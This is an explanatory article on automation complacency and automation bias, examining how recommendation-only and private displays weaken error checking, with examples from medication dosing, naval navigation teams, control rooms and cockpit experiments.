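# Automation complacency and the loss of shared checking when decision-support systems show only recommendations

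## Recommendations, evidence and checking: the basic terms

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The concern first arose in aircraft cockpits and now extends to hospital wards, control rooms and other places where people work from computer advice. Much of that advice comes from decision-support systems, which are software that helps a person decide. These systems can present evidence, such as a patient's weight and blood results or a ship's position, or they can recommend an action, such as giving a particular dose or steering a particular heading.

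Some workplaces have replaced wall instruments that showed evidence with handheld screens that show each person instructions. Colleagues who used to read the same gauge, and could correct each other's readings, may then have nothing in common to check. How much this matters depends on how many errors they used to catch that way and on how people respond to advice that is nearly always right.

### What the machine takes over

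Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. In drug dosing they look like this:

1. Gathering information. An electronic scale weighs the patient and sends the figure to the record.
2. Analysing it. Software converts pounds to kilograms, or estimates how fast the kidneys clear the drug.
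3. Choosing an action. Software turns the weight into a dose.
4. Carrying it out. A pump delivers the dose.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. To help someone choose an action, for instance, software may list every option, narrow the list to a few, or suggest just one. A ward may have an automatic scale and a dose calculator while a nurse still gives the injection by hand. Part of the point of the model is that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to work out doses now supervises a calculator, which is a different and perhaps duller job.

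A status display presents gathered and analyzed information about the state of the system or patient and leaves the choice of action to the user. A recommendation-only display gives the action to take without the observations behind it. Aviation researchers call this a command display. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two types of display in tests with pilots in simulated icing.

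A system can automate the choice of action and still show the evidence for it. A dose calculator that prints the patient's weight, the dosing rule and the dose automates as much as one that prints only the dose. The second calculator leaves out the intermediate observations, meaning any measurement or partial result between the raw input and the final recommendation. Examples include a weight, a compass bearing and the trend in a patient's blood pressure.

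### Two changes that often arrive together

Replacing evidence with recommendations is a separate change from replacing shared displays with private ones. Several team members can see a shared display at once, while only the user can see a private display. Navigating with other people provides everyday examples of all four combinations.

| | Shared | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | A paper map open on a café table, with the walkers around it | A map on one walker's phone, with a dot for her position |
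| **Recommendation only** | A car's satnav that announces "turn left" to everyone in the car | "Turn left" in the earphones of the cyclist at the head of a group |

People in the lower rows of the table have less material to check with, and the columns further across have fewer people who could do the checking. Passengers who hear "turn left" can object if they know the road, but they can't tell from the instructions that the driver typed in the wrong Newport. The walker with the phone has the information she needs to find a mistake, but she has to find it by herself. The cyclists behind the one with the earphones can't hear the instructions, so they just follow.

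Private displays can hinder shared checking even when they all show the same information. If four walkers had the same map on four phones, none of them would know which part the others were looking at, and nobody could point to a spot that seemed wrong and have the others see it.

If a hospital replaces a wall chart with handheld screens that show only doses, staff lose both the evidence behind the doses and a shared view of it. If errors then rise, nobody can tell from the rise alone which loss caused it. The two losses also need different remedies. Adding the patient's weight to each handheld screen restores the evidence but not the shared view. A large wall screen that shows only doses gives staff a shared view again, but without the evidence.

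### A dose error, step by step

In this invented case, a woman on a ward weighs 154 lb, or 70 kg, and somebody types 154 into a field that expects kilograms. Her drug is dosed at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, so she should get 0.1 × 70 = 7 mg, but the software calculates 0.1 × 154 = 15.4 mg. Its arithmetic is correct, but the dose is 2.2 times what it should be. The same mistake would inflate any dose that scales with weight by the same factor, because a kilogram is about 2.2 lb.

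Suppose the chart at the foot of a patient's bed shows "Weight: 154 kg", far more than she appears to weigh. The nurse who helped her out of a chair that morning could notice the discrepancy, as could the doctor who examined her, the physiotherapist or her husband. None of them needs to know anything about her medication, because they can compare the number with the woman herself.

Without the chart, the nurse, the doctor and the pharmacist each have a tablet computer that shows only "Give 15.4 mg". The husband and the physiotherapist can no longer help with the check. The dose is not obviously wrong to the other three, because it would be correct for a patient who weighs 154 kg, and such patients exist. To catch the error, one of them would have to know the rule, divide 15.4 by 0.1, and ask whether this patient really weighs 154 kg. Someone who has given the drug many times might also notice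 that 15.4 mg seems high. A good pharmacist could well do either, but the check now takes expertise and deliberate effort instead of a glance. Comparing screens would not help, because all three show the same dose, based on the same entry.

Real errors of this kind are easy to find. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, analysed 1,291 reports that Pennsylvania healthcare facilities filed between December 2008 and November 2015. Confusion between pounds and kilograms figured in 300 of them. About three quarters of all the events reached the patient, though only 11 caused harm. (These are counts of reports, so they give no idea of how often staff get a weight wrong.)

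One of those reports is close to the invented case. A physician entered a weight of 160 lb as 160 kg. The pharmacy prepared alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, for a patient of that weight. The nurses verified the dose using the same wrong weight and started the infusion. When someone noticed the error about 50 minutes later, the patient had received roughly 15.6 mg too much. The patient then bled into the chest and needed a breathing tube and a chest drain.

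This is a reason to doubt that showing people the evidence is enough. The nurses had the weight and checked the dose against it, but apparently nobody checked the weight against the patient until the infusion was nearly over. Comparing the weight with the patient tends to expose the mistake. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Safety Stories* (2018) describes a child whose chart gave a weight of 13.2 kg. During the operation, a physician's assistant remembered a weight of 6 kg from the last office visit, and when staff weighed the child afterwards, the weight was 6.2 kg. According to the Advisory, alert clinicians often find pound-and-kilogram errors by noticing that the documented weight does not fit the patient they know, but relying on their vigilance is not enough.

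A visible weight gives people the chance to object, but someone still has to act on the objection. In another report collected by Bailey and colleagues, a mother in the emergency department said that 21.7 kg did not seem right for her child. Staff recorded it anyway, and a later weighing on the ward gave 39.8 kg. A pharmacist may not even have the chance to object, because they may be unable to see the weight, depending on where in the record a colleague entered it.

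### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means monitoring a system less than its actual failure rate justifies. Light monitoring is not always complacent, because a system that rarely fails needs little of it. People can be complacent for years without anything going wrong.

Automation bias is the use of automated advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence when making a decision. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. This happens if the dosing software normally warns of failing kidneys but gives no warning one morning, and nobody looks at the blood results. A commission error is following wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. The nurse makes this error if she gives the recommended 15.4 mg when the chart in front of her shows "154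 kg" and the woman in the bed is of ordinary size.

If the nurse does not have the chart, it is debatable whether she has made a commission error, because little of what she can see contradicts the advice, but the patient still gets the same overdose. A low count of commission errors is therefore weak evidence in favour of a display that shows users little that could contradict its advice.

Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention plays a central role in both. The two are hard to tell apart in the case of the missing kidney warning, where one could say that the staff monitored too little or that they took the lack of a warning as evidence that all was well. A commission error can also start either way, since the nurse may never look at the chart, or may look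 at it and trust the tablet more. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment that gives a sense of the size of these effects. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave correct advice on 88, stayed silent on six and gave wrong advice on six.

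Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the six events with wrong advice, the aided students followed the advice 3.92 times on average, against instruments they knew to be accurate. They did so despite underestimating the aid's reliability, which they put at about 81 or 82% when it was 94%.

These were students with nothing at stake, using software from decades ago, but people behave similarly with newer tools. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The finding about effort matters for display design, because a wrong dose takes more work to check when the weight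 is hidden.

### When the advice is right

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. This result helps explain why organisations buy these systems. Recommendations save people time and calculation and often improve average results.

Medical studies have also found benefits from computer advice. Cochrane's *Computerized advice on drug dosage to improve prescribing practice*, a 2013 review of 42 trials, compared computer advice with doses that clinicians chose unaided. When clinicians had computer advice, patients on blood thinners had about a third fewer clotting events (rate ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94), and patients on insulin spent more time in the target range for blood sugar. The reviewers rated the quality of the trials as low, and for several drugs, including insulin, they found no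 evidence of an effect on deaths. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment with medical students, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but missing and wrong alerts led the students to make omission and commission errors.

By a rough calculation from Skitka's figures, users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than they would have without it on the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If the aid got worse and people kept behaving the same way, which is doubtful, it would stop giving a net benefit once it failed on about one event in five. Most systems used in cockpits or hospital wards presumably fail much less often.

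But the calculation counts every event as one point. On a ward, slightly better doses for a few patients do not make up for a dose that leaves another patient bleeding into the chest. The average can also improve while rare failures become harder to catch. Occasional errors are not a strong objection to a recommendation-only display, since the people it helps also made errors. It is harder to establish who still has the means to notice when the display is wrong.

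## How teams find errors through shared instruments

The best-known account of a team that checks itself through shared instruments is Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which draws on fieldwork he began on US Navy ships in 1984. Much of the book follows the crew of the USS Palau as they navigate the ship through San Diego harbour. Hutchins used the crew to argue for distributed cognition, the view that a group of people and their tools can together do thinking that none of the people does alone.

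### A position every three minutes

One person can usually navigate a large ship on the open sea, but near land, where the ship has little room to turn, a team of up to ten shares the work. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the team's procedure on the Palau. Two sailors stand outside, one on each side of the ship, with sights that have built-in compass scales. At an agreed moment they sight three landmarks and read off the bearing of each, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws each bearing on the chart as a line running back from its landmark, and the ship should be where the lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water at the same time. About three minutes later the team starts again.

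Each bearing is spoken twice, written down once and finally drawn as a pencil line, and several people handle it along the way. No one on the team follows everything that happens.

*Piloting*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, also recommends plotting a position at least every three minutes. A well-trained team needs no more than 30 seconds to measure, record and plot three bearings, so the navigator has most of the interval to think about the result. He can compare it with the position the plotter has already projected from the ship's last position, speed and heading, a method called dead reckoning. The measured depth should also match the depth printed on the chart at that spot. On many military ships, a second group plots positions from radar and shares one every third cycle.

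### The triangle as a residual

Two bearing lines are enough to give a position, but they also cross at a single point when one of the bearings is wrong, so the plotter would have no reason to doubt the position. A third line should pass through the same point. In practice it nearly always misses slightly, and the three lines enclose a small triangle, which navigators call a cocked hat. The size of the triangle is a residual, the amount by which redundant measurements disagree. A large triangle means that at least one measurement is wrong.

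Suppose three landmarks each stand one nautical mile from the ship, at bearings of 0°, 120° and 240°, and the recorder writes 102° instead of 120°. The other two lines still cross at the ship, but the wrong line is 18° off, so it misses the ship by 1 × sin 18° ≈ 0.31 nautical miles, or about 630 yards. The plotter can see from this gap that something has gone wrong, without knowing the correct bearing or suspecting anybody.

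Small errors are harder to judge, because some disagreement is normal. Burch calculates in *Notes on Bearing Fix Accuracy* that a 1° error shifts the line by about 60 yards if the landmark is 1.5 nautical miles away and about 280 yards if it is 8.5 miles away. The ship's movement adds to the spread. At 10 knots, the ship covers about 55 yards in ten seconds, so the sailors have to take their bearings at nearly the same time. A plotter who has drawn dozens of these triangles in the same harbour has a fair idea of how big they usually are.

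The triangle does not show which bearing is wrong. Each corner is where two of the lines cross, and MathWorks' *Fix Position* points out that the navigator has no reason to prefer one corner to another. Navigators take the centre of the triangle or the corner nearest to danger as their position, and draw a fourth line if they can. In the example, they could also look for the mistake by taking the second landmark's bearing again and comparing it with the log.

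*The Cocked Hat* (Bárány, Steiger and Toledo, 2020) proved that the triangle contains the ship only one time in four, a claim navigators had repeated since 1938 without a sound proof. The result holds if the three errors are independent, each is equally likely to fall to the left or the right, and every pair of lines is certain to cross. The explanation is simplest when the landmarks surround the ship. Each line passes to the left or right of the ship as seen from its landmark, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely combinations. The lines enclose the ship only if all three pass on the same side, which happens in two of the eight.

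Errors that come from the compass are not independent, because they shift all three bearings by the same amount. The lines still usually form a triangle instead of meeting at a point, since each one swings around a different landmark. To find this error, *Piloting* recommends plotting three lines before the ship leaves the dock. If they form a triangle, the navigator adjusts all the bearings by the same small steps until the lines meet, and the total adjustment is the compass error.

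The same triangle can mislead when the ship is under way. Burch shows that when the landmarks are 120° apart, a shared error enlarges the triangle but leaves its centre at the ship's position. When they are 60° apart, the same error produces a triangle of the same shape, but the ship is outside it.

A shared error leaves no residual when the ship and the three landmarks lie on the same circle. The compass error turns every line through the same angle, and by the inscribed-angle theorem the turned lines all meet at another point on that circle. The plotter sees three lines meeting exactly at a single point and has no sign that the position is wrong. If the circle has a radius of one nautical mile and the compass is 3° out, the plotted position is wrong by 2 × sin 3° ≈ 0.10 nautical miles, or about 210 yards.

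This is a common-cause error, in which a single source affects several checkers or channels and they fail together. The depth measurement might help because it does not depend on the compass, but drawing the lines more carefully would not.

### A position without a triangle

A satellite navigation system, such as GPS, supplies a latitude and longitude, which an electronic chart can display as a dot. The receiver normally picks up more satellites than it needs, so its software can check the measurements against each other. The dot doesn't show how closely they agree, so the crew learn of any disagreement only if the display also includes it.

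*Augmenting the Operator Function Model with Cognitive Operations* (Lee and Sanquist, 2000) compares paper and electronic charts, using observations aboard ships, interviews with navigators and instructors, and training manuals. On a paper chart, the person plotting a position can see at once how good it is, and so can anyone else who looks at the chart. The electronic charts of the time showed a number for the quality of the satellite signal, sometimes only through a menu, and many mariners had little idea what it meant. If the signal failed, a short alarm sounded and the system switched to dead reckoning. Anyone who missed the alarm would still see the ship following its planned course on the electronic chart, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did for more than 24 hours.

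The paper method has serious drawbacks too. It takes several people, and the plotted position is already out of date when the plotter finishes drawing it. *Piloting* points out that an electronic chart shows where the ship is now, not where it was two or three minutes ago. Lee and Sanquist found that electronic charts removed much of the work of keeping a ship on its track. They also cite studies in which workload fell and performance improved when one person, instead of as many as four, ran the bridge in routine conditions. Their own paper analyses tasks and does not count errors, and the equipment it describes is now more than 25 years old.

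They saw no technical reason why an electronic chart could not help mariners compare several estimates of position, but the charts they studied did not encourage it. Computers now draw a circle or ellipse around the likely position, so Bárány and colleagues call the triangle known as the cocked hat obsolete. An ellipse is easier to interpret than a triangle. But when one instrument is badly wrong, the triangle grows, while an ellipse calculated only from the layout of the landmarks and the assumed accuracy of the instruments stays the same size.

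### Who is in a position to notice

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) watched navigation teams on several ships and made audio or video recordings on three of the ships. They were surprised by how many errors the teams made. The positions that the teams finally reported did not show this, because the members had found and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves.

This evidence for shared instruments is encouraging but limited. "Virtually all" can only cover errors that a sailor or an observer noticed. The study also had no comparison group of similar teams with private screens, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the instruments and how much from training or discipline.

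Seifert and Hutchins worked out that to detect an error, a person needs access to the error or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and attention to spare. It also helps to look at the task from a different perspective. The sailor at the sight may see a bearing as just three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to turn those digits into a direction across the harbour, so a number that makes no sense is much more obvious to him. Seifert and Hutchins suggested replacing the partial compass dial at the sights with a full 360° one, so that the sailors there would think about directions too.

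The plotter also knows the sailors' job, because Navy navigators start by taking bearings and move on to plotting. A plotter who receives an odd bearing has probably made the same mistake himself. Seifert and Hutchins thought nobody had planned this overlap. Automating the junior job would save labour, but future plotters would then need to get that experience another way.

One of their examples shows how visible working lets a colleague catch an error. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, somebody asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured the distance the ship covers in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour, without allowing time for the return. A more experienced sailor who was watching pointed out the mistake.

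The correct method is to subtract the time needed to get home from the time available, then spend half of what remains going west. If the harbour is an hour away, three of the four hours remain, and the ship can continue west for an hour and a half. The experienced sailor caught the mistake while it was only marked on the chart. If the novice had worked on a private screen and announced a distance, his colleague would have had to do the calculation himself before he could object.

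Attention is the condition most likely to fail when it is most needed. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that a heavy workload causes more errors and leaves people less time to watch one another. Some ships therefore appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only monitors the others. However, the evaluator's skill might have prevented some of the errors if he had been doing the work.

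### Overhearing, glancing and a common record

In *Collaboration and Control*, Heath and Luff (1992) studied how colleagues in London Underground control rooms kept track of one another. On the Bakerloo line, a controller managed the trains while an information assistant made announcements to passengers. They sat side by side, facing a long diagram of the line that showed where the trains were. The assistant would overhear the controller talking to a driver or a signaller and begin preparing an announcement before anyone asked for one. Controllers also talked aloud, apparently to themselves, as they changed the timetable, which let their colleagues know what was coming. One person's glance at the diagram could lead the other to look there too.

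In *Is Paper Safer?* (1999), MacKay described how air traffic controllers near Paris used flight strips, paper slips, one per aircraft, on which they wrote their instructions by hand. Two controllers shared a board of strips. They could push a strip out of line to mark a possible conflict between aircraft, or hand a new strip directly to a colleague if it needed attention. Each could see at a glance what the other had written and moved.

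Both studies describe ordinary work in detail, much of it coordination. They show that a shared workplace supports several different activities, and that new equipment can affect each one separately. They do not measure how many errors the staff would have missed with private screens.

| What colleagues can do | Example | What may change with private screens |
|---|---|---|
| Overhear | The assistant hears the controller arrange a delay | If the controller types the change, there is nothing to hear |
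| See where someone is looking | A glance at the line diagram draws a colleague's attention to it | Colleagues can see that someone is looking at a screen, but not at which part |
| Consult a common record | Both controllers read the same flight strips | The record can survive, if everyone's screen shows it and people look |
| Object before an action | A sailor sees the novice's marks on the chart | The working may be invisible until the action is complete |

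Like the walkers with the same map on four phones, staff can keep a common record and still lose everything else in the table.

People who are able to object may still stay silent. The Nautical Institute's *Error Management* describes a ship that was in danger of running aground during a turn. Two members of the bridge team were concerned but said nothing, and neither noticed the other's unease. The Institute thinks a quiet word with the captain might have been enough.

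### From wall panels to workstations

Nuclear power plants are replacing control rooms in which operators could easily watch each other work. These traditional rooms have large boards, typically arranged in a U shape, with thousands of separate controls, instruments and alarms. *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms* (Savchenko, Medema and colleagues, 2017), from Idaho National Laboratory, examines how replacing the boards with screens affects the crew.

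Two reactor operators do most of the work in these rooms, following written procedures under a senior operator. Each board covers one part of the plant. When an operator walks over to the steam generator board, the senior operator can see this from across the room and check that it fits the current step of the procedure. This is mutual awareness, which means that team members know what the others are doing and attending to. Savchenko and colleagues distinguish it from shared knowledge of the plant. Three people could all have an accurate picture of the reactor without knowing which of them was about to close a valve.

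In a digital control room, operators typically sit at separate workstations, each with access to information about the whole plant. But a small screen shows only part of it at a time, so the operator has to search for the rest. Researchers call this the keyhole effect, because it resembles looking into a large room through a keyhole. It makes the plant harder to understand as a whole. Operators presumably also find it harder to follow what their colleagues are doing, since someone at a workstation looks much the same whichever page is open.

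According to Savchenko and colleagues, the senior operator may then lose the ability to supervise the others and become a passive observer. The crew have to talk more often because they must tell each other what they could previously see. But they may have the least time to talk during an emergency.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence in the paper is thin. It consists of a literature review and interviews with five control-room experts, and the researchers left operators' views for later work. They did not measure how often crews communicated or how many errors crews caught before and after an equipment change. They also warn against treating poor communication as proof of danger. Plants have redundant safety systems and second checkers, and crew members usually correct a misheard instruction immediately.

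Researchers could test how moving to workstations affects error detection by introducing the same faults in simulators of the old and new rooms, then comparing how many each crew finds and how quickly. This would be a better test than counting conversations, because crew members who talk more after the move might be checking each other more thoroughly or struggling to replace what they used to see.

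There are good reasons to modernise in the meantime. Hugo, Kovesdi and Joe (2018), in *The Strategic Value of Human Factors Engineering in Control Room Modernization*, note that the old equipment is expensive to maintain and that some parts are no longer available. Its complexity also makes it difficult for operators, who rely on familiarity and intense training. They report that digital control rooms in conventional power stations and other process industries have improved operators' performance and reduced costs. Savchenko and colleagues also list advantages of digital displays, including trend displays and more consistent controls. A graph can make a slow fall in water level obvious, while a needle shows only the current level.

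Wall panels could also mislead a whole crew. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a panel light went out when the control system signalled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Letting more people see the light did not give them an independent check on the valve.

Plants can have both workstations and mutual awareness. Savchenko and colleagues propose adding a "mimic screen" that shows the senior operator which system and procedure step each colleague is working on. This would restore some of what the senior operator used to learn by looking around the room, if he or she has time to check it.

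## Why people stop monitoring reliable automation

Checking an automated system takes time from other work. While a nurse compares a recommended dose with a patient's weight, another patient waits. If the nurse almost never finds a problem, the waiting patient will usually seem more urgent than the check. The main psychological explanation of automation complacency is based on this competition for attention. If this explanation is right, people should neglect an automated task most when the automation has worked reliably for a while and they have a lot of other work.

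### Steady automation and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. Forty participants used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

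After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, against about 82% for participants whose routine's reliability kept changing. Constant reliability, and not only high reliability, seems to have led people to stop looking, since some people in the constant group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This helps to rule out tedium as the cause of the misses, since it should have affected the people with nothing else to do most. People do get worse at spotting rare signals after watching for a long time, but *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) distinguishes this decline from complacency.

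Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in a cockpit. Some real systems fail once in 10 million hours of use, according to the same review. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment with failures that rare, so researchers have to assume that people behave similarly after 20 minutes with a mediocre routine and after years with an excellent one.

Incident reports provide some evidence from real work. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. People lost track of the situation mainly by failing to monitor, and the most common reason for this failure was distraction by another task. The analysts counted over-reliance on automation as a separate, less common reason.

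Distraction and over-reliance are hard to separate. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, when the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. They could all attend to the light only because they believed the autopilot was holding their altitude. Pilots who report incidents may also find it easier to admit to distraction than to over-reliance.

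### How the habit builds

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* puts attention at the centre of a feedback loop. Applied to a nurse with a dose calculator, it runs roughly like this:

1. The nurse starts with some tendency to rely on the calculator. It depends on how reliable and consistent the calculator is, how much of the work it does, and her own attitudes and experience.
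2. Other tasks compete for her attention, so she spends less of it on the calculator. She may skip the patient's weight, or glance at it without taking it in.
3. She now knows less about whether the dose suits the patient.
4. If the dose is right, she has saved time and nothing bad has happened. She becomes a little more likely to do the same next time.
5. If the dose is wrong, she may give it. If she finds out, her trust falls and she starts checking again.

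With a good calculator, step 4 almost always follows. Step 5 also depends on her finding out, and a patient who reacts badly to an overdose may just seem to be getting sicker from the illness.

Checking only a few doses can also distort her idea of how reliable the calculator is. Suppose it gives 1,000 doses, of which ten are wrong, and she catches 80% of the wrong doses she checks. She will find about eight errors if she checks every dose, but only about one if she checks one in ten. Unless she allows for how few doses she checked, the calculator will seem far more reliable than it is, and she will see even less reason to check.

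People seem to differ in how readily they enter this loop. Gawron describes a questionnaire that measures "complacency potential" with 20 statements, one of which is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. In an experiment with 40 students, high scorers were worse at monitoring an automated system. But they were also worse at a manual tracking task, which is odd if complacent people shift attention from the automation to their other work. High scorers also tended to report more everyday lapses, such as missing road signs (a correlation of 0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention.

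### What the aided students missed

The 1993 experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, while Skitka's first experiment for NASA compared automation with no automation. In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft in eight trials of just over eight minutes each. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge reset itself.

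The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, even though both groups had the same gauges and map. Pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing an event, so the aided students were failing to notice events rather than failing to know how to respond.

(Skitka's report also gives the aided students 65% accuracy on these six events, but 2.44 misses out of six means that they noticed 59%. The counts are more trustworthy, because they add up. The aided students gave 83.03 correct responses on the 88 events with correct advice, noticed 3.56 of the six unannounced events and resisted 2.08 of the six wrong instructions. The sum is 88.67, which matches their overall score.)

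The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, but they varied widely. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered this question afterwards, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often, as the feedback loop would suggest.

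It is less clear where the aided students' attention went. There was no significant difference in how well aided and unaided students tracked the moving target, though the aided students should have done better if the aid had freed them to concentrate on the joystick. They also found the session as difficult as the unaided students did and thought they had tried as hard. Perhaps the tracking score was too crude to register a small shift in attention, or perhaps some of the attention that people withdraw from automation isn't redirected to anything useful.

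People also follow wrong advice from newer systems. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with help from AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Expertise helped a little, but the tutors still erred about as often as Skitka's undergraduates, who followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

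### When looking less makes sense

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone monitoring several instruments should look least often at one that rarely shows anything needing attention. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that instrument fails. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look, then show that people looked less often.

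*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, so a sensible strategy does not fully explain their misses. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

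The objection also matters for display design, as a simple rule shows. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > C

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals a wrong recommendation, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose a dose calculator is wrong once in 100 times, a wrong dose costs $1,000 on average, and each check costs $5 of a nurse's time. With the patient's weight on the screen, the nurse has an 80% chance of spotting a wrong dose. A check then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8 on average, which is more than it costs. If a new display hides the weight and her chance falls to 30%, a check saves only $3 on average, so it is no longer worth her time.

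| Average per recommendation | Weight visible (d = 0.8) | Weight hidden (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that a check avoids | $8 | $3 |
| Total cost if she checks | $5 + $2 = $7 | $5 + $7 = $12 |
| Total cost if she does not check | $10 | $10 |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Do not check |

Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. The nurse catches 80 of them when the display shows the weight. When the weight is hidden, she could still catch 30 by checking, but she catches none because checking is no longer worth the effort. By this rule she acted sensibly both times, though an investigator who looked only at her behaviour might call her complacent. Hiding the weight raised the average cost from $7 to $10, and ordering her to keep checking would raise it to $12.

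Hiding the weight changes whether she should check only when the stakes are moderate, which with these values of q and C means a loss between $625 and about $1,667. If a wrong dose is likely to kill someone, she should check whether or not the weight is shown, though she is less likely to find the error when it is hidden. Hiding evidence may also make each check slower. If she has to walk to another computer to find the weight, and the trip takes more than $8 worth of her time, checking is not worthwhile even if it catches 80% of errors.

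Better automation can have a similar effect. If the calculator's error rate halves to one in 200 and the weight stays visible, a check saves only $4, so she stops checking. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 50 wrong doses now get through, up from 20 when the calculator was worse and she checked everything. The average cost still falls, from $7 to $5. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether $1,000 is an adequate figure for the cost of a wrong dose.

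The rule ignores that a nurse does not know q or d, and that she bears C while the patient bears most of L. It also ignores the harm done when a check leads someone to reject good advice, which can happen often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart.

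More detailed interfaces changed how often those participants followed the AI but did not help them distinguish good advice from bad. In terms of the rule, showing more information does not necessarily raise d. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a related finding that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile. Showing a patient's weight probably makes checking easier, because a nurse can compare it with the person in the bed, but a paragraph of reasoning that takes as long to verify as the original problem probably does not.

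It is hard to say whether Skitka's students broke the rule. They believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, and they had accurate gauges on the same screen, so checking took little effort and was almost sure to work. Given that, they should have checked. But they were taking part for course credit and lost almost nothing by pressing a wrong button, so they may have put a low value on L, the loss from an error.

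### Training with failures

A research group in Berlin avoided part of this problem by recording what people looked at. Participants, mostly engineering students, supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something went wrong, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could verify from tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers could compare what each person had opened with what a full check required. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a connection icon, so they had to divide their attention between checking and other tasks.

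A full check may not be the best use of someone's time, so this does not completely answer Moray and Inagaki. However, the researchers had warned participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Participants had also practised diagnosing faults by hand, so they had the manual skill that long reliance on automation can erode.

The group first tested training with failures on 24 people. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recall in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, and that these participants had generally checked less.

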